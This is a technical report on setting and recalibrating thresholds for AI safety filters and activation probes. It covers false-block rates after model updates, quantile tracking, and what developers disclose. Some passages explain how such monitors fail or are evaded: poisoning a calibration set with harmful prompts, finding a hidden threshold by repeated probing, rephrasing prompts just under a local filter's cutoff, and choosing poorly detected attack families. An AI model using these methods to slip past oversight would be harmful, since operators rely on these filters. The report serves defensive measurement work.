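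How the probe reads the prompt affects how the false-block rate changes after an update. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message. The false-block rate doubled in none of the nine cells and fell by more than half in three. One of those three was the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had more than doubled the rate under the original reading. Shire and Kim also selected new layers and training settings for the repeat, so the reading position may not explain the whole difference.

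In three of the second-phase updates, the text around the user's message changed along with the weights. For instance, Llama-3.1 adds a default system prompt that Llama-3 lacks. Operators edit system prompts far more often than they replace models, and those edits could also shift a probe that reads activations.

The fine-tuning experiments isolate one cause better because they start from one model and keep the prompt format fixed. After 25 steps of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-block rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target. After the same amount of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it was 1.6 times the target. Longer training did not make the problem worse. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, which fits the movement along w described above. But each result comes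 from a single training run on one model.

### Staleness judged by AUROC

An operator who checked only AUROC would have found nothing wrong in any of the 18 cells. Shire and Kim call a probe stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or more after the update (a "big drop") or ends below 0.70 (an "operational failure"). These criteria come from a larger study of the same problem, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which includes a probe only if its AUROC is at least 0.75 before the update.

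Duan trained probes for four tasks on two models and applied twelve kinds of update, which gave 2,520 results across layers and seeds. Quantization caused big drops in 1.9% of cases and no operational failures. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, caused big drops in 43% of cases and operational failures in 14%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes trained to distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

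These results show that some updates damage the ranking itself, which didn't happen in Shire and Kim's 18 cells. The median fall in AUROC after LoRA was 0.037 in Duan's study and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the gap.

Duan also recorded detection at a 1% false-block rate. This measure uses the threshold that gives 1% on the new scores, so it describes a filter whose τ someone has already reset. The median loss in detection was 3 to 12 points, depending on the task. For the probe that detects high-stakes conversations, detection fell by 12 points while AUROC fell by only 0.014. These figures are rough because the test sets had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% limit allowed one false block.

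Duan's reassuring result on quantization is best understood as being about ranking. Varshney notes that some quantization methods add constant offsets to activations, which could shift every score without changing their order. Neither Duan nor Shire and Kim measured the false-block rate at a fixed τ after quantization.

Tsatsos also judged probes by AUROC and concluded that an operator can reuse them after an update. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, an instruct model and a distilled model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. On a set of prompts the probes had not seen, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. But at the default threshold of zero, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the probes flagged was 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos did not set that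 threshold for a target rate, so the result only broadly supports Shire and Kim's. It does suggest that an operator can reuse a probe's weights but not its threshold, and Tsatsos advises recalibrating thresholds on new data.

Measuring how much the model has changed internally is not a good substitute for retesting the filter. In Tsatsos' study, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, and the angle did not predict the change in AUROC. Shire and Kim found that the activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had a similarity of at least 0.99 out of 1 at every layer they measured, yet the false-block rate more than tripled.

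### The two-moment model and a check without labels

The worked example described an update with two numbers, a shift and a stretch. Shire and Kim tested whether that is enough for real scores. Their two-moment model takes the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the benign scores before the update, and the corresponding μ₁ and σ₁ after it. It then moves each old score to

μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

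and counts how many of the moved scores reach τ. The model keeps the shape of the original distribution, so it doesn't need the scores to follow a bell curve.

In the second phase, the shift-and-stretch model's estimate of the change in the false-block rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the truth in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of those were easy because the rate had hardly moved. Among the 22 where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the estimate was right in 17, compared with nine for a version that used only the shift. An operator who corrected for a change in the average score but ignored the stretch would therefore often get the wrong rate. Because the model needs scores from after the update, it can't be used to forecast a change, only to explain one.

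The check built on this model needs no new labels. The operator keeps the benign prompts that set τ, runs them through the new model, and calculates the two means and standard deviations. If Q(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z, the estimated change in the false-block rate is

Q((τ − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)

and the check raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example it is 6.4. Shire and Kim tried this and three other checks at 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase, counting a combination as damaged if its false-block rate had at least doubled or halved:

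| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged ones cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated change in the false-block rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts at or above τ | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) flags nearly half the harmless updates because it reacts to changes anywhere in the scores, including far below τ. The estimate and the direct count perform about equally well. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, while the count depends on the few near τ. However, the count is easier to explain and does not assume a bell curve. An operator who has the stored prompts may as well do both.

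These percentages have no confidence intervals, and layers of the same model are far from independent. Performance also varied between models, and for Qwen2.5-7B the estimate caught on average only one of about three damaged layers. The checks use only benign prompts, so to measure detection the operator would also have to score labelled attacks through the new model.

### Resetting the threshold after an update

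If the rate has moved, the operator can choose τ again from the new scores of the same benign prompts. In the nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-block rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target with the stored prompts, and between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh ones. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, it also brought the rate back to within a factor of two of its target in all nine cells. These are averages over many splits, so one operator with one set of 1,000 prompts still faces the sampling error described earlier. The operator also needs a reference set that nobody else can alter, made up of benign prompts from the right population.

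Resetting τ restores the false-block rate but not necessarily the old detection rate. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, detection on the first dataset rose from 40% to 79% because the filter was blocking so much. Resetting τ lowered it to 35%, slightly worse than before the update. On the second dataset, detection was 71% before the update and 63% after the reset. In the other seven cells, detection after the reset was close to its original level or higher.

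Resetting the threshold works poorly when an update has made the filter's scores worse at separating attacks from benign requests. In Varshney's artificial data, choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift in scores, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the scores for attacks and benign requests moved closer together. Varshney recommends plotting the new scores against the old ones for the same prompts, since a pure shift and a loss of separation look different on the plot.

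Shire and Kim also tested repairs that leave out the benign reference set or keep τ where it was. One repair, which uses unlabelled traffic, finds τ's rank among 1,000 requests scored by the old model and sets the new τ at the same rank in a sample scored by the new model. When attacks made up 1% of both samples, the false-block rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. But when they made up 5% of the second sample, they filled the top ranks and pushed τ up. The false-block rate then fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

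Another repair keeps τ and recalculates the averages and spreads used to standardize activations before they reach the probe. Recalculating them on the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, gave 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. Recalculating them on traffic that was 99% benign gave 5 to 24 times the target, which was worse than no repair in eight of the nine cells. The original scaling placed zero midway between harmful and benign prompts, so recalculating it on mostly benign traffic moves ordinary requests to that midpoint, much closer to τ.

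Duan's preferred repair is realignment, which learns a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's and leaves the probe unchanged. In Duan's test, realignment repaired all 111 stale probes, with success defined as recovering half the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that realignment also preserved AUROC in their cells but often left the false-block rate wrong. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cells with one type of map, and in six of them with a more restricted type.

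A different probe design might reduce the need for repairs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes probes whose inputs are the angles between a prompt's activations and those of several hundred fixed reference prompts. If an update rotates all the activations together, those angles stay the same, and so do the probe's scores. These probes lost less AUROC after updates than ordinary ones did. But the paper evaluates them mainly by AUROC, so an operator using them would still have to score benign prompts through each new model to check whether τ gave the same false-positive rate as before.

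## Does recalibration restore a threshold, and for how long?

Recalibrating τ on new benign scores returns the false-block rate to its target on average, as Shire and Kim found after model updates, but it may not restore the old detection rate. Each reset is also subject to sampling error from its calibration set, and it lasts only until the scores or the traffic change again.

### The sampling error in each reset

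Suppose the example service recalibrates every week on 1,000 fresh benign prompts, and its traffic doesn't change. By the Beta result, the realised rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points around the 1% target. Successive thresholds come from independent samples, so the variances of their rates add, and the difference between two successive rates has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.31, or about 0.44 points. A move from 0.7% one week to 1.3% the next would raise false blocks from 7,000 to 13,000 a day, yet chance alone produces a change at least that large about 18% of the time.

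Recalibrating more often does not reduce this error, but pooling several weeks of prompts does. A threshold set on the last k weeks has a standard deviation of about 0.31/√k points. The cost is that the prompts are about k/2 weeks old on average. If drift changes the false-block rate at a fixed τ by d points a week, the pooled threshold is off by about d × k/2. Adding the squares of the two errors and minimising over k gives

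k³ ≈ 0.2 / d²

The best window is about four weeks when the drift is 0.05 points a week, and less than two weeks when it is 0.2 points a week.

### When to recalibrate

An operator can avoid needless resets by first checking whether the current threshold is still on target. To check, the operator takes a random sample of all requests, blocked or not, and a reviewer reads the blocked ones to remove the real attacks. In a sample of 1,000, the reviewer reads about 11 requests. The operator can count the requests that passed as benign without review because so few of them are attacks.

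The number of false blocks in the sample follows a binomial distribution. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 1.0% chance of three or fewer and a 1.4% chance of 18 or more. A simple rule is therefore to recalibrate τ only if the audit finds at most three or at least 18 false blocks. For a sample of 10,000, the limits are 80 and 121.

The table shows how long a weekly audit takes to notice a change:

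| True false-block rate | Chance of an alarm, 1,000 requests | Average wait | Chance of an alarm, 10,000 requests | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 4 weeks | almost 100% | 1 week |
| 1.0% (no change) | 2.4% | 42 weeks | 4.5% | 22 weeks |
| 1.5% | 25% | 4 weeks | 99% | 1 week |
| 2.0% | 71% | 1.4 weeks | almost 100% | 1 week |

A rise in the false-block rate from 1% to 1.5% adds about 5,000 false blocks a day. The small audit takes four weeks on average to detect the rise, which allows about 140,000 extra false blocks. The larger audit nearly always detects it on the first attempt, and the reviewer has to read only about 110 blocked requests a week.

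An alarm can go off even if the traffic hasn't changed, because the threshold may have been off target since the operator set it. Resetting it on another 1,000 prompts would replace one random error with another of the same typical size. With 10,000 prompts, the standard deviation of that error falls to 0.10 points.

The operator should also draw a new sample for the reset instead of reusing the one that raised the alarm. Suppose the true rate of false blocks is still 1%, but the audit found 18 among 1,000 requests by chance. Setting τ at the tenth-highest score in that sample would lower the true rate to about 0.53%, and the filter would miss more attacks.

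### Cisco's fixed scale for scores

Vendors who retrain a filter often have a further problem, which is that customers have written the old thresholds into their own policies. Cisco gives the example of a customer whose blocking tier flags one benign request in 1,000. Retraining the model should not silently change that to one in 200 or one in 20,000. The method that Berlin developed there recalibrates the whole range of scores at each release, so that the customer's number can stay the same:

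1. Score a large set of benign inputs with the new release and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Give each score the false-block rate that a threshold at that score would produce. For the k-th highest of n scores, the estimate is (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), a slight correction to k/n.
3. Fit a curve through these pairs, so that the software can look up the raw score for any false-block rate.
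4. Match each rate to a fixed public scale, on which 0.10 means 10%, 0.30 means 1%, 0.50 means 0.1% and 0.70 means 0.01%. Between these points, the scale is linear in the logarithm of the rate.
5. Fit a second curve that converts raw scores directly into scores on the public scale, and ship it with the model.

Suppose 1% of benign requests score above 0.62 in one release and above 0.81 in the next. Recalibration maps both raw scores to 0.30, so a customer who blocks at 0.30 blocks about 1% of benign requests before and after the update. A customer who wants to block 0.5% uses a threshold of 0.36 in both releases.

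Berlin's public test used card-fraud data, with no prompts or AI filters. On legitimate transactions held out from calibration, the realised rates were 10.05% for a 10% target and 1.02% for a 1% target, and the rates for the stricter targets described earlier were also close. This shows that the curve works when there are about 60,000 benign examples from the same source. But the test did not retrain the detector and compare two releases, which is the method's intended use.

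Berlin also used a favourable detector, choosing logistic regression because its scores stay distinct at very low false-block rates, whereas a boosted-tree model's scores bunched together at around 0.1%. Many guard models also have bunched scores, which no conversion can fix. For rates too low for the sample to measure, the method extends the curve in a straight line, which Berlin says adds no statistical evidence.

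The method also depends on benign traffic staying much the same between calibration and use. If customers start sending a new kind of legitimate request that scores high, the false-block rate at every score on the scale changes at once. New attacks do not have this effect because the scale uses only benign scores, but for the same reason it does not measure detection. In the test, blocking at a score of 0.50 caught 83% of the fraud, but a detector that caught almost none could have the same scale. Policies that combine filters must be measured separately. If a customer blocks whenever either of two filters reaches 0.50, the combined false-block rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.2%.

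OpenAI's current moderation guide says that policies built on category scores may need recalibration as the model changes, and it leaves that work to the customer. A customer can watch for such changes by rescoring stored benign prompts, as after any model update, which costs little because the moderation endpoint is free. Using the same prompts each time removes most of the sampling noise from the comparison.

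### Adjusting the threshold after every request

Instead of waiting for an audit, an operator can move τ slightly after each benign request:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + γ(errorₜ − α)

Here errorₜ is 1 if the filter blocked the request and 0 if it let the request through, α is the target rate, and γ sets the step size. With a 1% target, each false block raises τ by 0.99γ and each benign request that passes lowers it by 0.01γ. The two movements cancel when the filter blocks one benign request in 100. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) call this rule quantile tracking in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*.

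Its guarantee needs no assumption about the traffic except that the scores are bounded. Adding up the updates over T benign requests gives

average error − α = (τ at the end − τ at the start) / (γT)

If scores lie between 0 and 1, τ can't drift far outside that range, because it falls when it is above 1 and the filter blocks nothing, and rises when it is below 0 and the filter blocks everything. The average false-block rate is therefore within (1 + γ)/(γT) of the target, even if the traffic changes or an adversary chooses the requests. With γ = 0.01 and correct labels for all 999,000 benign requests in a day, the example service's false-block rate for the day would be within about 0.01 percentage points of the 1% target.

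The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a filter can meet it while working very badly. With γ = 1, a false block at τ = 0.5 would raise τ to 1.49. The filter would then let everything through, including attacks, until about 49 more benign requests had passed, but its long-run false-block rate would still be 1%.

A small γ makes τ steadier but slower to adapt. On the bell curve used earlier for benign scores, γ = 0.078 gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.12, the same as calibrating on 1,000 prompts. Correcting most of a small error then takes about 480 labelled benign requests. Cutting γ to a tenth of that reduces the standard deviation to about 0.04 but raises the number of requests to about 4,800. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set γ to a tenth of the highest recent score, but their main examples, forecasts of Covid deaths and electricity demand, had target error rates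 of 20% and 10%. At a 1% target, errors are much rarer, so the tracker has less information for adjusting τ.

The rule is also much slower to lower τ than to raise it. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and an update subtracts 0.10 from every score, so the filter blocks almost nothing. Each benign request lowers τ by at most 0.000001, so the correction takes at least 100,000 labelled requests. An operator who labels 1,000 a day would need 100 days, and the filter would miss extra attacks throughout. If an update raises scores instead, each false block raises τ 99 times as far as a benign pass lowers it.

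Shrinking the step size γ over time can help when traffic is stable. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that the error rate then settles at its target instead of only averaging out to it. But if traffic changes after the steps have become small, the tracker takes a long time to catch up.

### Late and missing labels

The tracker needs to know whether each blocked request was benign, and in practice someone has to read it first. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to late labels. For scores between 0 and 1, if no label arrives more than D requests late, the average error is within

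1/(γT) + (D + 1)/T

of the target. The second term is roughly the longest delay divided by the length of the run. If labels can be a day late, the bound after 30 days allows a gap of more than three percentage points, which is no help with a 1% target. This is a worst case, and ordinary traffic should do better.

Delayed labels can cause harm when the false-block rate changes suddenly. Suppose a model update raises the rate to 15% for a day, and all the labels arrive the next morning. With γ = 0.01, the accumulated updates push τ about 1,400 units above the top of its scale, which is 1. The filter then blocks nothing for about two weeks, because it takes 14 days at zero to bring the average back to 1% after a day at 15%. An operator would much rather accept the bad day and reset τ. Prompt labels avoid most of this problem because the tracker adjusts τ before a large excess of false blocks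 builds up.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes another way to handle delay, for a method that asks for labels only on some rounds. If labels can arrive n rounds late, the operator runs n copies of the method in turn, so that each copy has any label it asked for before its next request. For the example service, a one-day delay would require about a million copies, each handling one request a day.

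If labels are missing at random, the tracker can compensate by multiplying each labelled update by 1/p, where p is the probability that a request gets a label. Wang and Simeone analyse a version in which labels arrive either immediately or never, and show that the expected average error is within 1/(γT) + 1/(pT) of the target. If reviewers label one request in 1,000, each step is 1,000 times larger, so γ has to be much smaller to keep τ stable, which increases the 1/(γT) term.

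Weighting works only if the chance of getting a label doesn't depend on whether the filter made an error. Appeals break this condition, because only people whose requests were blocked have a reason to appeal. Suppose 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal and the tracker treats every other block as a real attack. It will keep lowering τ until its measured false-block rate reaches 1%, by which point the true rate is about 17%.

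### Resetting τ or retraining the filter

Moving τ cannot help if new attacks score like benign requests. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how many more jailbreaks a filter misses as such attacks appear. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

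They then compared this detector with versions retrained every week on all the data so far, using either human labels or the detector's own verdicts as labels. They made the comparison at fixed false-block rates, so the results already allow each detector the threshold that gives that rate:

| Training | Detection at 0.1% false blocks, after one month of labelled data | Detection at 0.3% false blocks, after one week of labelled data |
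|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Retrained weekly, human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 99.7% | 97.3% |

Resetting τ would leave the old detector's detection rate at 95.8%, while retraining raises it to 99.7%. Out of 1,000 such attacks a day, the old detector would miss 42 and the retrained one would miss three. Because of the same design, the table doesn't show how the false-block rate would change if the operator retrained each week and kept the old τ.

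Retraining on a detector's own labels worked well only when the detector started out accurate. With just a week of labelled data, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-block rate if it was retrained this way and 98.0% if it was never retrained. The self-trained detector also did poorly on unfamiliar methods. Of the attacks that drew a harmful answer from the model, it caught 10% of those made with AutoDAN and 14% of those made with GCG, which adds an optimised suffix. The drift in the dataset was probably gentler than in real use, because most of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on one website, and the researchers used the site's votes to simulate how often people would use each one.

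*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at the security company Sangfor that retrains its filter when someone confirms a new kind of failure. The system generates about 4,000 examples of the new threat and similar benign requests, then trains a new version of the filter from the base model on everything collected so far. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The filter gives its verdict as the first word of its output, so updates change the model rather than adjusting a numerical threshold τ.

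Retraining improved the filter's ability to separate attacks from benign requests. On requests that used role-play to disguise their purpose, the original filter caught 97.4% of attacks but also blocked 66.9% of benign requests. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of attacks and blocked 1.7% of benign requests. On requests for help with gambling, the share of attacks caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the share of benign requests blocked fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. Moving the threshold alone would not normally have improved both rates.

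However, the system's release rule does not keep the false-block rate steady. The system releases a new version if F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and F1 on earlier threats has fallen by no more than five points. On a test set that is half attacks, a guard that catches 99% of them can reach an F1 of 95% while blocking 9.4% of benign requests. An operator with a 1% target for false blocks would have to measure them on ordinary traffic before each release and, if the guard exposes a score, set τ again.

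### How a filter changes its next calibration set

A filter in use affects the data available for its next recalibration. The simplest mistake is to calibrate only on requests that passed, for example because the service stores only completed conversations. The highest-scoring 1% of benign requests is then missing from the data, and a new threshold set to block 1% of the remaining benign requests blocks the next 1% as well. If the service repeats this every month, the false-block rate reaches about 11% after a year, although each recalibration appears to meet the 1% target. To avoid this, the service has to record scores before blocking and sample from all requests.

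Adding successful appeals to the calibration set has the opposite effect and raises τ. Suppose the service combines 1,000 random benign prompts with 20 successfully appealed prompts. All 20 scored above the old τ, as did about ten of the random ones, so the tenth-highest score is well above the old threshold. The realised false-positive rate falls to about 0.32%. Under the bell-curve model, detection drops from 80% to about 67%, and the service misses about 330 attacks a day instead of 200.

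Appeals are more useful for finding the kinds of request that a filter gets wrong, but a few reports can still mislead. *LiSA* (2026) presents a method for adapting guardrails from occasional user reports of mistakes. According to the paper, generalising too far from a handful of these reports can make a guardrail refuse too broadly or rely on permissive rules that have little support.

Attackers can exploit the same route if they can get their prompts into the calibration set as benign examples. Shire and Kim tested this by adding high-scoring harmful prompts to a reference set of 1,000. When they added ten, the most that a 1% target allows to score at or above τ, the reset threshold caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat, partly because this makes their training loop harder to poison.

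Users also change their behaviour in response to the filter. Someone whose harmless prompt is blocked may send it five more times, which puts five extra copies near the top of the next calibration set and raises τ. Others learn to avoid the words that trigger the filter, or leave the service. Benign scores then fall, and an operator who keeps a 1% target will lower τ and start blocking requests that used to pass. The lower threshold may catch more attacks, but the false-block rate stays around 1% however carefully legitimate users write. Counting repeated prompts separately and tracking how many users stop after a block would help an operator distinguish these reactions from a change in what people want to ask.

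## Should threshold uncertainty be reported, and who should control changes?

An operator who recalibrates a filter knows its target, the data used to set τ and the date of the last reset. The people whose requests it blocks usually know none of this, and customers who buy a filter often know little more. Reporting the uncertainty in τ would help both groups, as long as the operator also states which data and filter version the figures apply to.

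### What developers disclose

Developers tend to describe how they chose a threshold without giving its value. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* gives detection rates at a 1% false-block rate, but not the τ that produces that rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) requires the first stage of a two-stage cybersecurity filter to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample representative of real traffic. Anthropic lists in detail which cybersecurity requests Fable 5's filters should block and says it can adjust the safety margin, but doesn't give a number for it. Amazon Web Services' *GuardrailContentFilter* expresses confidence in words, as none, low, medium or high.

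Error rates are easier to find, but they are reported in forms that are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers the company's free moderation model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after answering. The table also includes Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4, a guard model.

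| Filter | Published figures | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 | Catches 97.5% (larger model) and 88.7% (smaller) of attacks at 1% false blocks | Private benchmark |
| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | Catches 41% to 69% of unsafe answers, with 3% to 11% false blocks | In-house test set |
| OpenAI, second stage for GPT-5.3-Codex | Catches 77.8% of risky prompts and 88.8% of risky answers, with precision of 37.1% and 24.1% | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by experts |
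| OpenAI, moderation model | Area under the precision-recall curve of 0.637 to 0.950, depending on category | Public data from 2024 or earlier |
| Anthropic, self-assessment | Flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at 1% false positives | Conversations with Fable 5 |

Only the two Meta rows give both a false-block rate and a detection rate for attacks. Readers can't calculate the false-block rate of OpenAI's second stage from its precision alone, because the rate also depends on the share of risky answers in the test set, which the card does not give. The monitor flagged about 15% of non-risky answers if 5% of all answers were risky, and about 70% if 20% were. The test cases were hard, so both figures probably overstate false blocks in ordinary traffic.

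Separate rates for each stage also leave it unclear how well the whole filter performs. If the first stage caught exactly 90% of risky answers and the second caught 88.8% of those it received, the filter would catch about 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the combined performance of the two stages, which is more useful.

Zhang and colleagues' 78% measures agreement with another, stronger classifier, not the detection rate for all misuse. A conversation that both methods miss does not lower it. But they also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the figure leaves out some of what self-assessment catches. OpenAI's moderation figures do not use a threshold, but the model needs one to return a yes-or-no flag for each category.

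Meta reports results at a different threshold from the one developers get by following its instructions. The sample code picks whichever label is more probable, which is equivalent to a threshold (τ) of 0.5. When Biswas set the threshold for 1% false blocks on another set of prompts, the larger model's τ was 0.004 and the model caught 47% of direct attacks, compared with 97.5% in Meta's test. Part of the gap may come from the choice of attacks, since Meta counts only explicit attempts to override instructions, but a buyer cannot tell how much without access to the private benchmark.

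*Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, reports the filter's results at the default setting. The filter caught 97.3% of attacks in one dataset and blocked 3.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. The page gives the false-block rate to seven decimal places but omits the number of prompts. The rate exactly matches three false blocks in 95 prompts. If that was the sample, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 9%. Meta recommends fine-tuning the filter on an application's own data, which changes the scores, so the published rates would then no longer apply.

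Neither OpenAI nor Meta gives uncertainty intervals for the Prompt Guard, GPT-5.3-Codex or moderation figures. OpenAI does give them elsewhere. In one test for the Astra card, the model without its filters refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 94.4%.

Change histories mostly record edits to documents. The Astra card has a dated change log in which OpenAI corrects some health results after finding a misconfigured test. Anthropic keeps a similar log in the system card for Fable 5. Neither log lists every threshold change with the error rates before and after it.

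The Astra card comes closest, in an outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The safeguarded system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for an earlier OpenAI model. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from about 1%. Reporting only the first result would have hidden this increase in false refusals. The test counts the model's own refusals as well as filter blocks, so it does not isolate the effect of a threshold.

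### Reasons to report the uncertainty

Without intervals, a buyer can mistake noise for a better product. Suppose one vendor claims 80% detection at 1% false blocks and another claims 85%, and each tested its filter on its own 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 attacks. With the bell curves used earlier and refitted intervals, each estimate is uncertain by about seven points and the difference between them by about ten, so the five-point lead could easily be due to chance. If both vendors used the same prompts, some of the noise would cancel, making the comparison more precise.

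A test result with no failures should also be reported with an interval. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single-turn requests about cyberattacks. If those techniques were a random sample of the ones attackers use, the result would still be consistent with up to 9.5% of attackers' techniques working.

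Reporting would also warn customers when a filter's performance is fragile. The number of calibration scores at or above τ is useful and free to publish. Even a customer who knows no statistics can see from a count of ten that a few odd prompts could have determined the threshold. Detection rates slightly above and below the current τ would reveal cases like SAA, where detection went from almost complete failure to almost complete success with a two-percentage-point increase in false blocks.

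The people a filter wrongly blocks have a different interest, which is to know how often it makes that kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that developers can temporarily lose access to some models if suspicious activity exceeds "defined thresholds". If a company does not give each of its users an identifier, the whole company can lose access. OpenAI writes that it is still calibrating its systems and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic.

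A company cannot work out its own risk from that. OpenAI does not explain whether access depends on the number of flags or the share of requests flagged. If the checks wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, a company that sends 10,000 a day would get about ten false flags daily, while one that sends 100 would get about one every ten days. Large companies would therefore be much more exposed to a limit on the number of flags, while small ones would be more likely to cross a limit on the share by chance.

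### Whether disclosure helps attackers

OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, leaving out information that could help attackers. Concern about helping attackers is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on what an operator would publish.

Knowing τ helps an attacker who can see the filter's scores but is nearly useless to one who can't. If a service uses a filter that anyone can download, an attacker who knows τ can rephrase a prompt on their own computer until it scores just below the cutoff, without sending the service anything suspicious. If the service itself returns scores, keeping τ secret adds little protection. An attacker who can write prompts with a range of scores can find τ by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie, and ten well-chosen prompts locate it to within about a thousandth of the scale.

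Detection rates for individual attack families are riskier to publish. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks from nine families and 5% from a tenth. An attacker who picks a family at random each time gets through on 14% of attempts. If the operator suspends an account after three blocks, that attacker has a 36% chance of getting through before being suspended, while one who has read the detection rates is almost certain to succeed. Secrecy helps less when new accounts are free, because the uninformed attacker can open another account and try again.

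The false-block rate is much less useful to attackers because it describes harmless requests. It also matters most to ordinary users, so the case for publishing it is strongest.

### Score scales and old data

Raw thresholds cannot be compared across filters, as Biswas's three detectors showed. This is a good reason to publish error rates instead of τ, and to express uncertainty as a range of false-block rates. A developer who releases a filter for others to run should still publish a reference τ and the exact filter version, because users need both to reproduce the claimed operating point. Publishing a reference τ is different from an operator revealing the cutoff used on a live service.

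An interval can also give false assurance. The example service's range of 0.48% to 1.70% covers only random variation in the calibration sample. After an update like the worst one Shire and Kim measured, the true rate could be 15%, but the old interval would look as precise as before. It is better to attach a date, a population and a list of changes that would invalidate the interval than to omit it, because a bare "1%" would mislead readers at least as much. OpenAI's moderation document, published in June 2026, includes some of this information, stating that its tests date from September 2024 and cover no later datasets or models.

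Operators might also choose test data that make the filter look better than it is, as the Dolly prompts did for MTK, or count blocks inside a safety margin as intended. Someone outside the company has to be able to check both choices.

### A public report and an auditor's report

These objections largely no longer apply if operators publish error rates but give only auditors τ, the scores near it and the attack families the filter detects least reliably. Some of the necessary access already exists. Four private testing companies received feedback, unavailable to ordinary users, from several stages of Astra's safeguards. Anthropic has promised US government partners early access to new models and their safeguards. It also says it will share the safeguards it builds after serious jailbreaks so that the government can test them independently.

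Giving auditors private access is of limited use to the public unless they publish numbers. Anthropic reported that the US government reached a favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, but its account gave no miss rate. The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.3-Codex gave a more useful result. In about ten hours, its testers built a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. An auditor can publish a figure like that without revealing the jailbreak.

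### A one-page report for the example service

The report below uses the bell-curve filter from earlier sections. The audit, attack families, transfer tests and dates are invented. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | τ is the tenth-highest calibration score; the filter blocks at or above it | Public |
| Value of τ | 2.33, for filter version 4.2 | Auditors |
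| Target | Block 1% of benign requests | Public |
| Calibration set | 1,000 benign requests drawn at random from all traffic, 9–15 November 2026, after reviewers removed attacks | Public |
| Realised rate expected from calibration | 0.48% to 1.70% | Public |
| Realised rate in an audit, 23–29 November | 112 of 10,000 benign requests, or 1.12% (0.93% to 1.35%) | Public |
| Detection on all test attacks | 800 of 1,000, or 80% (77% to 82%) | Public |
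| Detection by family | Direct jailbreaks: 372 of 400, or 93% (90% to 95%) | Auditors |
| | Role-play: 246 of 300, or 82% (77% to 86%) | Auditors |
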